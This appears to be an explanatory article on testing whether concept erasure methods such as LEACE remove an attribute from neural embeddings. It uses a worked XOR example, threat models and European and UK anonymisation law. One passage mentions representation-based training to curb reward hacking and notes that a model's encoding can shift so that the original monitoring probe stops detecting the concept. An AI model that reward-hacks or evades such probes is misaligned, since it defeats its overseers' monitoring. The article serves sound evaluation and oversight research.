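# Choosing the right adversary when testing whether a concept has been erased from a neural representation

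## What concept erasure removes and what a test of it can show

Concept erasure techniques edit a neural network's internal vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. The attribute might be the gender of the person in a biography, the part of speech of a word, or the presence of a chest tube in an X-ray. Researchers use erasure to make automated decisions fairer, to protect privacy when institutions share vectors instead of raw data, and to find out what a network relies on. To check that it worked, they usually train a classifier to predict the attribute from the edited vectors and see whether it fails. If it does, a stronger classifier or the network's own later layers may still be able to use the attribute, and papers that ran different tests have reached opposite conclusions about the same method.

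The phrase "concept erasure" has a second meaning. In work on image generators, it means updating the model's parameters until the model stops drawing something. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), for example, uses guns as one of its target concepts. The aim is to remove an ability from the model, and researchers test for this by examining the images it generates. Unlearning, which attempts to remove facts from language models, belongs in the same category. Erasure from representations instead changes a vector after the network has computed it and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

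### Layers, representations and probes

A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for an input is the input's representation at that layer. People often call it an embedding when it is stored or released for later use. No single number in the list has to represent anything a person would recognise, and information about gender, for example, may be spread across hundreds of numbers.

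A probe is a classifier trained to predict an attribute, here the concept Z, from a representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the usual setup. A network f, already trained for its own task, maps an input x to a representation f_l(x) at layer l. A second classifier g is trained separately on labelled examples to predict Z from f_l(x).

A probe's score depends on g and its training examples as well as on f, so it is easy to overinterpret. A powerful probe can memorise its training labels, so a high score may reflect the probe more than the network. A different probe might find an attribute that this one missed, so a low score does not prove that the attribute is absent, although people often treat it as proof. Even a perfect score does not show whether f uses what g found, because g plays no part in the network's own computation.

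### Why people erase concepts

Fairness was the first use to attract much attention. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) gave hiring and loan approval as examples of decisions that should not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. They divide a classification network into an encoder, which is everything before the last layer, and a linear last layer that turns the encoder's vector into a decision. They apply their eraser to the encoder's vectors and refit the last layer on the edited vectors. The hope is that if the last layer cannot extract gender from these vectors, its decisions cannot depend on gender. They caution that such decisions may still fail other standards of fairness, such as equal error rates across groups.

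Privacy is a more recent motive for erasure. Medical institutions have begun to share embeddings instead of images, because embeddings are easier to store and send, and training new models on them takes little compute. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study a data custodian who releases embeddings of chest radiographs so that recipients can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The same embeddings may reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, which is evidence of past invasive treatment that nobody authorised the recipients to look for. The custodian can run every vector through an eraser before release but cannot control what anyone does with the vectors afterwards.

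The remaining use of erasure is scientific, to test whether a network relies on a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a network uses a property for its task, removing the property should make it worse at the task. They removed properties such as part of speech from the representations of the language model BERT, ran the prediction layer on the result, and measured the change in its word predictions. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, asked the same kind of question about a network that classifies particle jets, comparing LEACE with random erasers of equal rank. The inference needs care in both directions. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out that erasure determines whether an attribute can still be recovered, commonly by a linear probe, and that successful erasure does not necessarily mean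 a decision has stopped relying on the attribute.

### What an eraser is

An eraser is a function r that takes a representation x and returns an edited vector r(x). *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) requires that the edited vectors not predict the concept and that they preserve as much as possible of what x contained. The second requirement makes the problem hard, because mapping every vector to zero would satisfy the first.

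An eraser is fitted on examples with known values of Z, but it can normally be applied without knowing Z. Some variants also use each example's true label when applied, which allows a smaller edit. EleutherAI, a research group behind LEACE, warns in a blog post that these variants can add new information about the concept to the vector in nonlinear form.

Three methods recur throughout the literature.

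Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method in *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict Z, then removes from every vector the component that the classifier used. Other directions may still carry the concept, so INLP trains a new classifier on what is left and removes its component too. It repeats this until no new classifier predicts Z better than always guessing its most common value.

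R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looks for the best deletion directly by treating the problem as a game: one player picks a projection that removes a fixed number of dimensions, and the other, knowing the projection, picks the linear predictor with the lowest loss. The first player wants that lowest loss to be as high as possible. Searching over all projections is intractable in general, so R-LACE searches a larger, smoother set that contains them and alternates small improvements for each player. (Writers often call the game minimax. The corrected version of the paper makes it maximin, with the projection chosen first, because the order turns out to matter.)

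Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs no search. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) derives a formula for the eraser that blocks linear predictors with the smallest average change to the vectors. The formula relies on a fact about means.

### Linear guardedness and equal means

A linear predictor multiplies each coordinate of x by a fixed weight, sums the results and adds a constant. *Null It Out* called a set of vectors linearly guarded if no linear classifier could predict Z more accurately than always guessing the majority value. Belrose and colleagues replaced accuracy with loss, a penalty for prediction errors. They define a representation as linearly guarding Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex when the penalty for an average of several predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. Most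 linear probes are trained with the logistic loss, which is convex.

They proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group defined by Z has the same mean vector. The proof is short when the concept has only two values.

Suppose the two groups have the same mean vector. Any linear predictor's average prediction for a group equals its prediction for the group's mean vector, so its average prediction is the same for both groups. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss within each group is at least the loss from giving everyone that average prediction. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant guess.

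Now suppose the means differ. Under the logistic loss the best constant guess is p, the share of examples with Z = 1. Start from that guess and let the predictor put a tiny weight on the coordinates of x. The rate at which the loss changes with those weights is −Cov(x, Z), the negative of the covariance, which measures how each coordinate rises or falls together with Z. And

Cov(x, Z) = p(1 − p) × (mean of x when Z = 1, minus mean of x when Z = 0).

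If the class means differ, the covariance with Z is not zero, and a small step from the best constant predictor in the direction of that covariance gives a linear predictor that has a lower loss than the constant. Linear guardedness, equal class means and zero covariance with Z are therefore equivalent.

Linear guardedness is a weaker condition than the name suggests. For example, a coordinate might equal 0 for every patient without a chest tube and, for patients with one, −1 in nine cases out of ten and +9 in the tenth. Both groups average 0, so the coordinate linearly guards tube status, and a logistic regression fitted to it gives everyone the same score. Yet the linear threshold rule "tube if the value is below −0.5" correctly classifies every patient without a tube and nine in ten of those with one. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem does not cover it. Equal means also do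 not force AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, to 0.5 for every linear score, as He and colleagues point out. In the example, ranking patients from the lowest value to the highest gives an AUROC of 0.9.

Equal means guarantee that every linear score has the same average in both groups. Belrose and colleagues call this statistical parity. The share of each group that falls on one side of a cut-off can still differ, as it does here.

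### The LEACE formula

Many maps would equalise the means. Among affine maps, which are linear maps plus a constant shift, LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared change to the representation:

r(x) = x − S^(1/2) P S^(+1/2) (x − m)

Here m is the mean representation and S is the covariance matrix, whose entries measure how each pair of coordinates varies together. S^(1/2) is the matrix square root of S. S^(+1/2) is the pseudoinverse of that root, which undoes S^(1/2) in every direction in which the data vary and maps all other directions to zero. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of S^(+1/2) Cov(x, Z), which is the part of the rescaled space that covaries with the concept.

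The formula is easiest to read from the right. Subtracting m centres the vector. S^(+1/2) then "whitens" it, rescaling the space so that the data have equal variance in every direction. P keeps only the part that covaries with Z, S^(1/2) returns that part to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from x. For a binary concept P keeps a single direction, so LEACE removes at most one dimension out of what may be hundreds. Multiplying out the matrices in that case gives

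r(x) = x − d × [dᵀS⁺(x − m)] / [dᵀS⁺d]

where d is the difference between the two group means and S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S. All the change lies along d, and the fraction sets how much of d to subtract from each vector. Between one group mean and the other, the fraction changes by exactly 1, so the gap of d disappears.

LEACE uses whitening to limit how much erasure changes the representation. Belrose and colleagues give a small example in which the first coordinate and Z are independent coin flips, each −1 or +1, and the second coordinate is their sum. Only the second coordinate depends on Z. Setting it to zero erases Z with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, which erases Z just as completely with a mean squared change of 1, because the first coordinate accounts for part of the second.

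An even smaller edit is possible if r may be any function of x. EleutherAI also derived that version, but it requires estimating the expected value of Z for each possible x, which is hard in high dimensions.

In practice, m, S and the covariance with Z are estimates from a finite sample, the fitting data. The means are equal on that sample. On new examples from the same source they will usually be close, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will be equal.

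### No information, and no information a given reader can use

When the classes have equal means, one kind of reader cannot recover the concept. To describe what other readers could still recover, we need a definition of information that depends on who is reading. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides one. Its motivating example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt them. The same messages are nearly useless to an analyst who cannot break the cipher.

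Xu and colleagues make the reader explicit through a predictive family V, the set of functions from which the reader may choose, on condition that the reader is always free to ignore the input. The V-information that x carries about Z is

I_V(x → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | x)

where H_V(Z | x) is the lowest expected logarithmic loss that any member of V achieves when it sees x, and H_V(Z) is the lowest it achieves without x. If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information, which is zero only when x and Z are statistically independent. If V contains only linear classifiers with a logistic output, it is zero whenever x linearly guards Z. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define guardedness in exactly these terms, as V-information below some small threshold, and note that zero mutual information would be a stronger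 demand. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, make that stronger demand when they define perfect nonlinear guardedness.

A representation can meet the linear condition but badly fail the nonlinear one. If one group is tightly clustered and the other is widely scattered around the same mean, a classifier that squares the coordinates can tell them apart.

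Processing a message can never increase its Shannon mutual information with another variable, but it can increase V-information. Decryption, for example, turns an unusable ciphertext into usable plain text. Similarly, further computation on an erased vector may allow a simple classifier to read the concept from it when it could not before.

Researchers disagree about how much protection erasure should aim for. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) treats linear erasure as a restricted case that assumes adversaries use only linear predictors. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) define the goal as protection against every adversary. Belrose and colleagues had two reasons for stopping at the linear case. First, interpretability research suggests that networks often encode features in linear subspaces, so linear erasure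 may be enough to affect the network itself. Second, they conjectured that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no edit can block a general nonlinear adversary without badly damaging the representation. In the worst case, the vector could contain the concept in encrypted form. The first reason applies much more to scientific uses of erasure than to privacy, where the person reading the vectors can choose any classifier.

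### One reader failed

In the hospital example, the custodian fits LEACE, trains a logistic regression to detect chest tubes from the same erased vectors, and gets an AUROC of 0.5. This result was guaranteed, as He and colleagues point out. The group means are equal on the fitting data, so an optimally fitted logistic probe gives every patient the same score, and a constant score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The test confirms only that the software computed the formula correctly. Repeating it on held-out patients would measure how well that probe does on new data, but it would not tell the custodian what a recipient could detect with a nonlinear model or by also knowing each patient's diagnosis.

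An audit of this kind shows that one reader failed to recover the concept, but the custodian needs to know whether a different reader, the one who will receive the files, would also fail. Sometimes the first result implies the second. If no member of a large family of predictors can beat a constant guess, then no member of a smaller family inside it can either, under the same loss and on the same data. A failure of all nonlinear classifiers would therefore cover the linear ones, but failure of the smaller family doesn't imply failure of the larger one. Even the valid inference requires the whole family to fail, and an experiment shows only that one trained model did, which may have had too few examples or a poor training run.

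## An example worked by hand: one representation, several verdicts

A representation small enough to check by hand makes it easier to see whether one reader's failure tells us anything about another. Suppose we toss two fair coins independently and score each +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The first coin, z, is the concept to erase, and the second, a, is the task the representation should still serve. A network represents each pair of tosses by three numbers, x = (z, a, az). The third number is +1 when the coins match and −1 when they differ, so it encodes their exclusive or (XOR) as a sign.

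| z | a | Original vector (z, a, az) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

The LEACE formula uses the covariance matrix S. Each coordinate averages zero and always squares to 1, so its variance is 1. Because the means are zero, the covariance of two coordinates is the average of their product. The three products are z·a, z·az = a and a·az = z, and all of them average zero. S is therefore the identity matrix, and whitening changes nothing. Only the first coordinate covaries with z, so LEACE subtracts it and leaves (0, a, az). The mean squared change is 1.

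Both groups now have the mean (0, 0, 0). The erased vector linearly guards z exactly, with no sampling error to argue about.

### A head with fixed weights

Suppose a task classifier, with weights fixed before the erasure, computes the score a + 0.5z and selects everyone who scores above 0.9. On the original vectors, only people with z = a = +1 pass, with a score of 1.5. The classifier therefore selects 50% of the group with z = +1 and nobody from the other group, although half of each group has a = +1. After erasure the score is a, and the classifier selects 50% of each group. Its accuracy rises from 75% to 100%.

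This good result depends on the head's weights. Another head might compute a + az and use the same threshold. That head does not use the first coordinate, so erasure does not affect it. Before and after erasure, it selects 50% of one group and 0% of the other, even though its average score is zero in both groups.

### Choosing a linear rule by loss or by accuracy

Because the group means are equal, a linear probe trained with logistic loss assigns every example a 50% chance of z = +1, so its average loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

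If we choose the rule for accuracy instead, we can guess z = +1 when a + az is above 1 and z = −1 otherwise. This is right at three of the four points, or 75% of the time. No line does better, because it would have to get all four points right, with the two z = +1 points on one side and the two z = −1 points on the other. Both pairs have their midpoint at the origin, so the origin would have to be on both sides of the line, which is impossible.

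Training with logistic loss doesn't select this rule because its one mistake incurs a large loss. The loss at a point is log(1 + e^(−margin)), where the margin is the score multiplied by z. With the score a + az − 1, the margins are 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the average loss is about 1.00, worse than the 0.69 of a constant guess. Accuracy counts that mistake as one error, however confident it was. AUROC doesn't detect the rule either. Each group is symmetric about the origin, so every linear score, including the one behind the 75% rule, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

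The difference matters to anyone who uses erasure to make yes-or-no decisions fairer. When two groups are the same size, a threshold rule used to guess z has an accuracy of 50% plus half the difference between the groups' selection rates. So if the best accuracy is 75%, some linear decision can select the groups at rates 50 percentage points apart, as the head a + az does. Ravfogel and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for balanced groups in their work on log-linear guardedness, and the bound requires defining guardedness by accuracy.

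In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) built a data set on a single line that shows how far loss and accuracy can diverge. Most positive examples sit at a small distance M to the right of zero and most negative ones at the same distance to the left, but a fraction ν of each class sits on the wrong side at distance 1. A threshold at zero misclassifies only that fraction. When M equals ν/(1 − ν), both class means are zero, so the coordinate satisfies linear guardedness perfectly, yet with ν at 1% the threshold is still right 99% of the time. If M is any smaller, minimizing the standard convex losses gives a rule with the two classes swapped, which misclassifies 99% of the examples.

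Forcing a linear classifier to make many mistakes is harder than equalising the group means. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed deleting the direction that joins the two group means, which in the coin example gives the same vector as LEACE. They judge an eraser by how many mistakes the best linear classifier must make afterwards. Deleting this direction always equalises the means, but they proved that for some data sets in d dimensions, whichever single direction is deleted, some linear classifier misclassifies at most about 1/d of the smaller class. If that class has 7,500 examples in 300 dimensions, the classifier makes at most about 25 mistakes.

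Their experiments looked much better than this worst case. On word vectors labelled masculine, feminine or neutral, a linear classifier trained after the projection scored 34.1%, against 33.3% for chance. But standard training minimises a convex loss, so the experiment did not search for the most accurate rule. Ben-David and colleagues note that this search is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. One can try every line when there are four points in a plane, but with hundreds of dimensions an evaluator will usually have to report that nobody ran this adversary.

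Whether the concept counts as erased from (0, a, az) depends on the definition of erasure. The vector fails the accuracy standard that Ravfogel and colleagues set for INLP but passes the convex-loss standard of *LEACE*. INLP would still stop at this vector, because it trains its classifiers on a convex loss.

A probe can classify every example correctly and still have a loss close to that of the constant guess. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability barely above one half. If that probability is 51%, the loss is 0.67, close to the constant guess's 0.69, but the accuracy is 100%. Multiplying the classifier's weights by a large number would bring its loss close to zero, so this can only happen if something keeps the weights small, such as a strong penalty on their size. It is still a good reason to report a probe's accuracy next to its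 loss.

### Readers that take a nonlinear step

A linear head with four classes can recover z completely if its class scores are a + az, −a + az, −a − az and a − az. A different class has the highest score at each of the four points, so the predicted class identifies the point. Two of the classes correspond to z = +1 and the other two to z = −1. Each score has the same average in both groups, and the leak comes from picking the highest score, which is a nonlinear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues used the same arrangement of four clusters to introduce a general theorem about multiclass heads.

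A nonlinear probe can recover z every time by multiplying the two surviving coordinates, since a·az = z. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes such cases by polynomial degree: a probe needs degree two to represent an XOR, however much data it gets.

A representation can pass a degree-two test and still encode z. If we toss a third coin b and keep the vector (a, b, abz), no coordinate and no product of two coordinates covaries with z, so a quadratic probe trained with logistic loss is at chance. But the product of all three coordinates is z. Adding more coins in the same way hides z from probes of any given degree, so an evaluator who stops at that degree will miss it.

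The network can also do the nonlinear step itself. A ReLU layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. One unit can compute the sum a + az and another −a − az. If z = +1, one unit outputs 2 and the other 0. If z = −1, both output 0. Adding the outputs gives |a + az|, which is 2 or 0, and subtracting 1 gives z. A linear probe that was at chance on the erased vector can therefore recover z perfectly one layer later. Whether trained networks contain such units is an empirical question.

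### A reader who knows the task label

The erased vector is (0, 1, z) for people with a = +1 and (0, −1, −z) for people with a = −1. Someone who knows a can therefore fit one linear probe per group and read z off the third coordinate, with opposite signs in the two groups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) calls this test "oracle-conditioned leakage" and finds that low linear leakage overall does not generally imply low leakage within task classes.

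He et al. instead fit a single linear model to everyone, with the task label as an extra input. Here the label is already a coordinate of the vector, so the extra input adds nothing, and the attacker stays at chance because a linear model cannot multiply its inputs. They also run a small neural network, which can multiply them. A linear attacker given the task label therefore scores 100% on this vector if it can use a separate probe for each label, and 50% if it can't.

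### Two other erasers

Both of the alternatives below delete two coordinates, so they change the vector twice as much as LEACE does.

The first eraser keeps only az. Whatever z is, az is +1 half of the time, so the vector is statistically independent of z, and even the most powerful reader can't predict z from it better than chance. But anyone who also knows a can recover z by multiplying az by a. This is how a one-time pad works, with a as the key. He and colleagues use the same construction to show that perfect erasure over the whole population can coexist with full disclosure to someone who knows the task label. Because az is also independent of a, the eraser makes the representation useless for its purpose. The fixed head a + 0.5z now gives everyone a score of zero, so it treats everyone equally but selects nobody.

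The second eraser keeps only a. It preserves the task perfectly, and its vector is independent of z. Knowing a as well reveals nothing more about z, because the vector contains only a. TC-LEACE, the task-conditional eraser of He and colleagues, gives the same result here because it removes the directions that covary with the concept inside each task group. Those directions are (1, 0, 1) when a = +1 and (1, 0, −1) when a = −1, which together span the first and third coordinates.

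Even this eraser is a fixed map that lets the second coordinate through, so someone who can retrain the layers before it can put information about z in that coordinate. If they make it a + 0.5z, it takes four distinct values. Its sign still gives a, and a nonlinear probe can recover z from the value. Retraining only the later layers would not recover z, because no information about z reaches them.

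Refitting the eraser after the retraining would catch this particular change, but not necessarily every change. Against a refitted LEACE, the retrained layers could write a and az, the same encoding the example started with. *LEACE* does not settle whether ordinary training would find such nonlinear encodings when erasure is part of the training process.

### Erasers against adversaries

The entries give the reader's accuracy in guessing z, where 50% is chance, except in the first and last rows.

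| Adversary | No erasure | LEACE: (0, a, az) | Keep only az | Keep only a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed head a + 0.5z: share selected if z = +1 / z = −1 | 50% / 0% | 50% / 50% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 50% |
| Linear probe, logistic loss | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Linear rule chosen for accuracy | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Four-class linear head, read by its predicted class | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
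| Nonlinear probe | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Linear probe after one ReLU layer | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Reader who knows a, one linear probe per value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Someone who retrains the earlier layers, then probes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task accuracy of a retrained classifier for a | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The example is artificial in three ways. The two coins are independent, so a carries no information about z. If the task and the concept were associated, as pneumothorax and chest tubes are, a alone would help predict z. The distribution is also known exactly. With real data the group means are estimates, and He and colleagues show that for a strongly represented concept, the squared difference left on new data grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. Finally, every reader in the table already has the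 best function of its kind, whereas a real nonlinear probe has to learn to multiply from examples.

The example's most convenient choice is the size of the third coordinate, az, which varies exactly as much as a does and is therefore easy to read. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a toy network in which a linear readout can recover both an input feature and the XOR of two features, but the XOR needs weights of up to 13.3, compared with 4 for the feature. Training a probe usually penalises large weights, so a nonlinear probe trained on few examples could miss az if it were small, even though LEACE had left it in the vector.

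We also don't know how often language models have a separate direction for the XOR of two unrelated features. In the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a commenter who tried to replicate the effect on another model reached over 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR. Another commenter pointed out that computing a plain "or" gives about 75%. In the coin example, a linear rule chosen for accuracy also gets 75%. Logistic regression would get only 50% on four equally common, symmetric points, so a trained probe that reaches 75% is using some asymmetry in the data, though not necessarily an XOR direction.

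## Writing down the threat model before choosing a test

In the coin example, the verdict depended on the choice of reader. With a real system, the evaluator has to make that choice before running any tests, by writing down a threat model. The threat model describes who might exploit leftover information about the concept, what they see and know, and what they can compute and change. The evaluation adversary, meaning the reader used in the test, should have at least the same abilities. Without a written threat model, evaluators can easily end up testing against whichever probe they already have code for.

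### Seven questions

1. Who receives the vector? The reader may be software, such as a firm's scoring model or the network's own next layer, and software of this kind isn't trying to recover anything. If the reader is a person, the threat model should also cover anyone who could get the vectors from them. He and colleagues define their attacker as a curious recipient or any other party that obtains the release.

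2. What else do they see? A hospital may also hold a patient's diagnosis and the original X-ray. Inside a language model, the extra information is at other token positions. The model computes a separate vector for each token (a word or part of one), and its attention layers copy information between positions. Erasing gender from the vector for "nurse" does not remove it from the vector for "she", so a later layer can copy it back.

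3. What labelled data do they have for the concept? He and colleagues suggest that a participating hospital could train a tube classifier using the clinical records of its own patients, then apply it to everyone else in the release. A test probe should get as many labelled examples as such a hospital could collect. A scoring model with fixed weights needs none.

4. What can they compute? This sets the predictive family and the effort that goes into searching it. A person with a laptop can train a small neural network, so testing only linear classifiers needs a justification, for example that the reader is a linear scoring model.

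5. Do they know the eraser? Knowing the LEACE formula does not restore the component that it subtracted. But someone with the eraser and a public image model can embed and erase any labelled collection of X-rays, which gives them as many training examples as they can find images. They can also process one patient's X-ray and look for the matching vector in the release.

6. Can they change the network's weights? If they can retrain the layers before the eraser, they will read different vectors from those the evaluator tested.

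7. What counts as success? The answer needs a measure, since accuracy, loss and AUROC can disagree, and a baseline. Someone who knows that a patient has pneumothorax can already guess that the patient probably had a chest tube. He and colleagues call this imputation. They show that the best AUROC from the diagnosis alone is 1/2 + |β|/2, where β is the share of patients with tubes who have pneumothorax minus the same share among patients without tubes. If those shares are 80% and 20%, β is 0.6 and the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.8. No eraser can take that knowledge away from a recipient who has the diagnosis, so the custodian should measure what the embedding adds to it.

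### What common deployments imply

| Deployment | Who reads the vector | What else they have | Adversary to test | Sign that the erasure failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house scoring model | The firm's task classifier | Other inputs to the score, such as a postcode | The classifier with its current weights, and a refitted one if the firm will refit it | Decisions still depend on the concept |
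| Embeddings shared with hospitals | Hospital staff, or anyone who gets a copy | Tube records for some patients, and often diagnoses | New linear and nonlinear classifiers, trained with and without the diagnosis | The embedding reveals more about tubes than the diagnosis does |
| Interpretability experiment | The network's later layers | Other token positions and any connections that skip the eraser | The later layers as they are, and probes on their outputs | Later layers recover the concept |
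| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads the model | The weights, the code and their own data | A fine-tuner with a stated budget of data and computation | The concept becomes readable again |

When a model's weights are open, a user can delete the eraser if it is a separate step in the code. A developer can sometimes build the eraser into the weights, but the user can still retrain them.

One system may need several of these tests. If a hospital uses embeddings to score its own patients and also shares them, a good result for the scoring model does not show that recipients can't recover the erased concept.

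### Which verdicts imply others

Say that an erasure passes against a reader if the reader cannot beat the best constant guess. A pass against a predictive family W then covers any smaller family V inside it, because the lowest loss in W cannot be higher than the lowest in V:

H_W(Z | x) ≤ H_V(Z | x) ≤ H(Z)

where H(Z) is the loss of the best constant guess. If the first and last terms are equal, the middle one must equal them too. Failures carry over in the opposite direction. If a linear probe reads the concept on held-out data, every family that contains the probe can read it too. It therefore makes sense to run the cheapest attack first and stop if it succeeds.

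The rule requires the same data and the same loss. LEACE's guarantee is for convex losses, so it does not cover the yes-or-no decisions of a fixed linear head such as a + az.

It also requires that one family contain the other, and there is more than one nonlinear family. Akbari and colleagues discuss erasers such as kSAL, which map the vector to a larger set of nonlinear features and then erase the concept linearly there. This only stops linear readers of the same features, so someone who applies a further nonlinear function to them may still recover the concept.

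The order no longer holds when a reader has side information. In the coin example, the eraser that kept only az passed against every function of the vector, yet a linear probe recovered z for a reader who knew a. If the baseline also changes, an eraser can pass against a reader who has the task label and still fail against one who lacks it. The reader with the label has to predict the concept better than the label alone allows, while the other only has to beat a constant guess.

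In fact, He and colleagues prove that the two verdicts can be incompatible. Suppose that within each diagnosis, patients with and without tubes have the same mean vector: m₁ for those with pneumothorax and m₀ for those without it. If we then pool the diagnoses, the mean for patients with tubes minus the mean for patients without them is

β(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if tubes and pneumothorax are unassociated (β = 0) or if m₁ = m₀, in which case the embedding linearly guards the diagnosis as well. So when the two are associated and the embedding still carries a linear signal for the diagnosis, an erasure cannot pass the linear test both within each diagnosis and in the whole population. If a custodian requires both in that case, no linear model can use the resulting embedding to predict the diagnosis.

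The rule also excludes readers with access to something that bypasses the eraser. For example, no test result for the "nurse" vector covers a layer that also receives the "she" vector. But if the later layers compute only from the erased vector, their output is a function of that vector, so a pass against all functions covers them, even if someone retrains them. It does not cover retraining of the layers before the eraser.

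### A five-level ladder of readers

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give a formal ordering of readers. They train models using penalties or rewards based on the models' representations, for example to discourage reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score. Such training can change how the model encodes a concept, so that the original linear probe no longer detects it. The researchers then ask how much of that probe they have to change before it can read the concept again.

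| Level | What may differ from the original probe | What a successful reading tells someone testing an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same direction | Nothing | The original probe still works |
| 2. Linear refit | The direction | Linear information remains, possibly in a new direction |
| 3. Nonlinear refit | The direction and the kind of classifier | The erased vector still encodes the concept, perhaps only nonlinearly |
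| 4. Other layer | The layer as well | The concept is available elsewhere in the network |
| 5. Other model | Everything; a separate model reads the input or output | The input or output reveals the concept, whatever the erased vector contains |

Fel and colleagues built the ladder for people who want to keep monitoring the concept. If a refitted linear probe works, those people can continue monitoring, but a hospital trying to hide chest tubes has failed to hide them. Fel and colleagues also distinguish between encoding a concept and relying on it. In their example, a résumé-screening model can acceptably represent an applicant's gender as long as its decision does not depend on it. An in-house scoring model may therefore be acceptable even if the concept can be read at any level of the ladder.

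The rule of implication applies to the first three levels because they use the same vector and progressively larger families. It doesn't apply at level 4, where another layer may come before the eraser or receive information that bypasses it. A higher level means that more of the original probe has changed, not necessarily that the reader is stronger. When Fel and colleagues tested LEACE in the middle of a trainable vision model, a nonlinear probe could still read the concept at that layer, and linear probes could read it again within two layers.

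The ladder has no level for a reader who knows the task label or one who retrains the network, and it doesn't specify how many labelled examples the reader has. An evaluator has to decide these points separately.

### When the law sets the adversary

European data-protection law provides an externally defined adversary. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. Under its Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the "means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation in control of the data or by another person, taking into account objective factors such as cost, time and the available technology. The adversary can therefore be someone other than the intended recipient, but attacks that are possible only in theory are excluded.

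The legal test is about identifying a person, whereas concept erasure is about reading an attribute. An embedding could completely hide whether a patient has a chest tube and still be personal data, because someone with the original X-ray could match the embedding to the patient. So passing an erasure test does not make data anonymous, but the law's way of specifying an adversary is still useful.

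In EDPS v SRB, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU considered whose means of identifying people count. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent the firm Deloitte comments from shareholders of Banco Popular, with the names replaced by codes. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* reports that the Court held such data might not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the Court rejected the SRB's argument that the recipient's position also decided whether the SRB had to tell shareholders about the transfer, because the data were personal for the SRB when it collected them.

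The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection regulators, applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). In one example, which is close to the shared embeddings, a hospital sends excerpts of patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute can do. They also become personal data for the institute if it is reasonably likely to pass them on to someone who may be able to identify patients. The Board cautions against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone, and it gives a contractual ban less weight than a legal one. It also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster.

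Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining a person's training data from it is insignificant, whether by direct extraction or through queries. The assessment should consider direct access to the model. Regulators may expect different levels of attack testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use, so the legal threat model also differs between the open-weight developer and the firm with an in-house model.

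The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a "motivated intruder" in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* This person wants to identify someone, is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and is willing to ask around. For valuable data, the organisation should also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to break the law. A public release needs stronger protection than a release to a defined group, because the organisation can rarely take the data back. A reasonably competent person can train a small neural network on a file of vectors, so an audit that used only linear probes would be hard to defend under either the British or the European standard.

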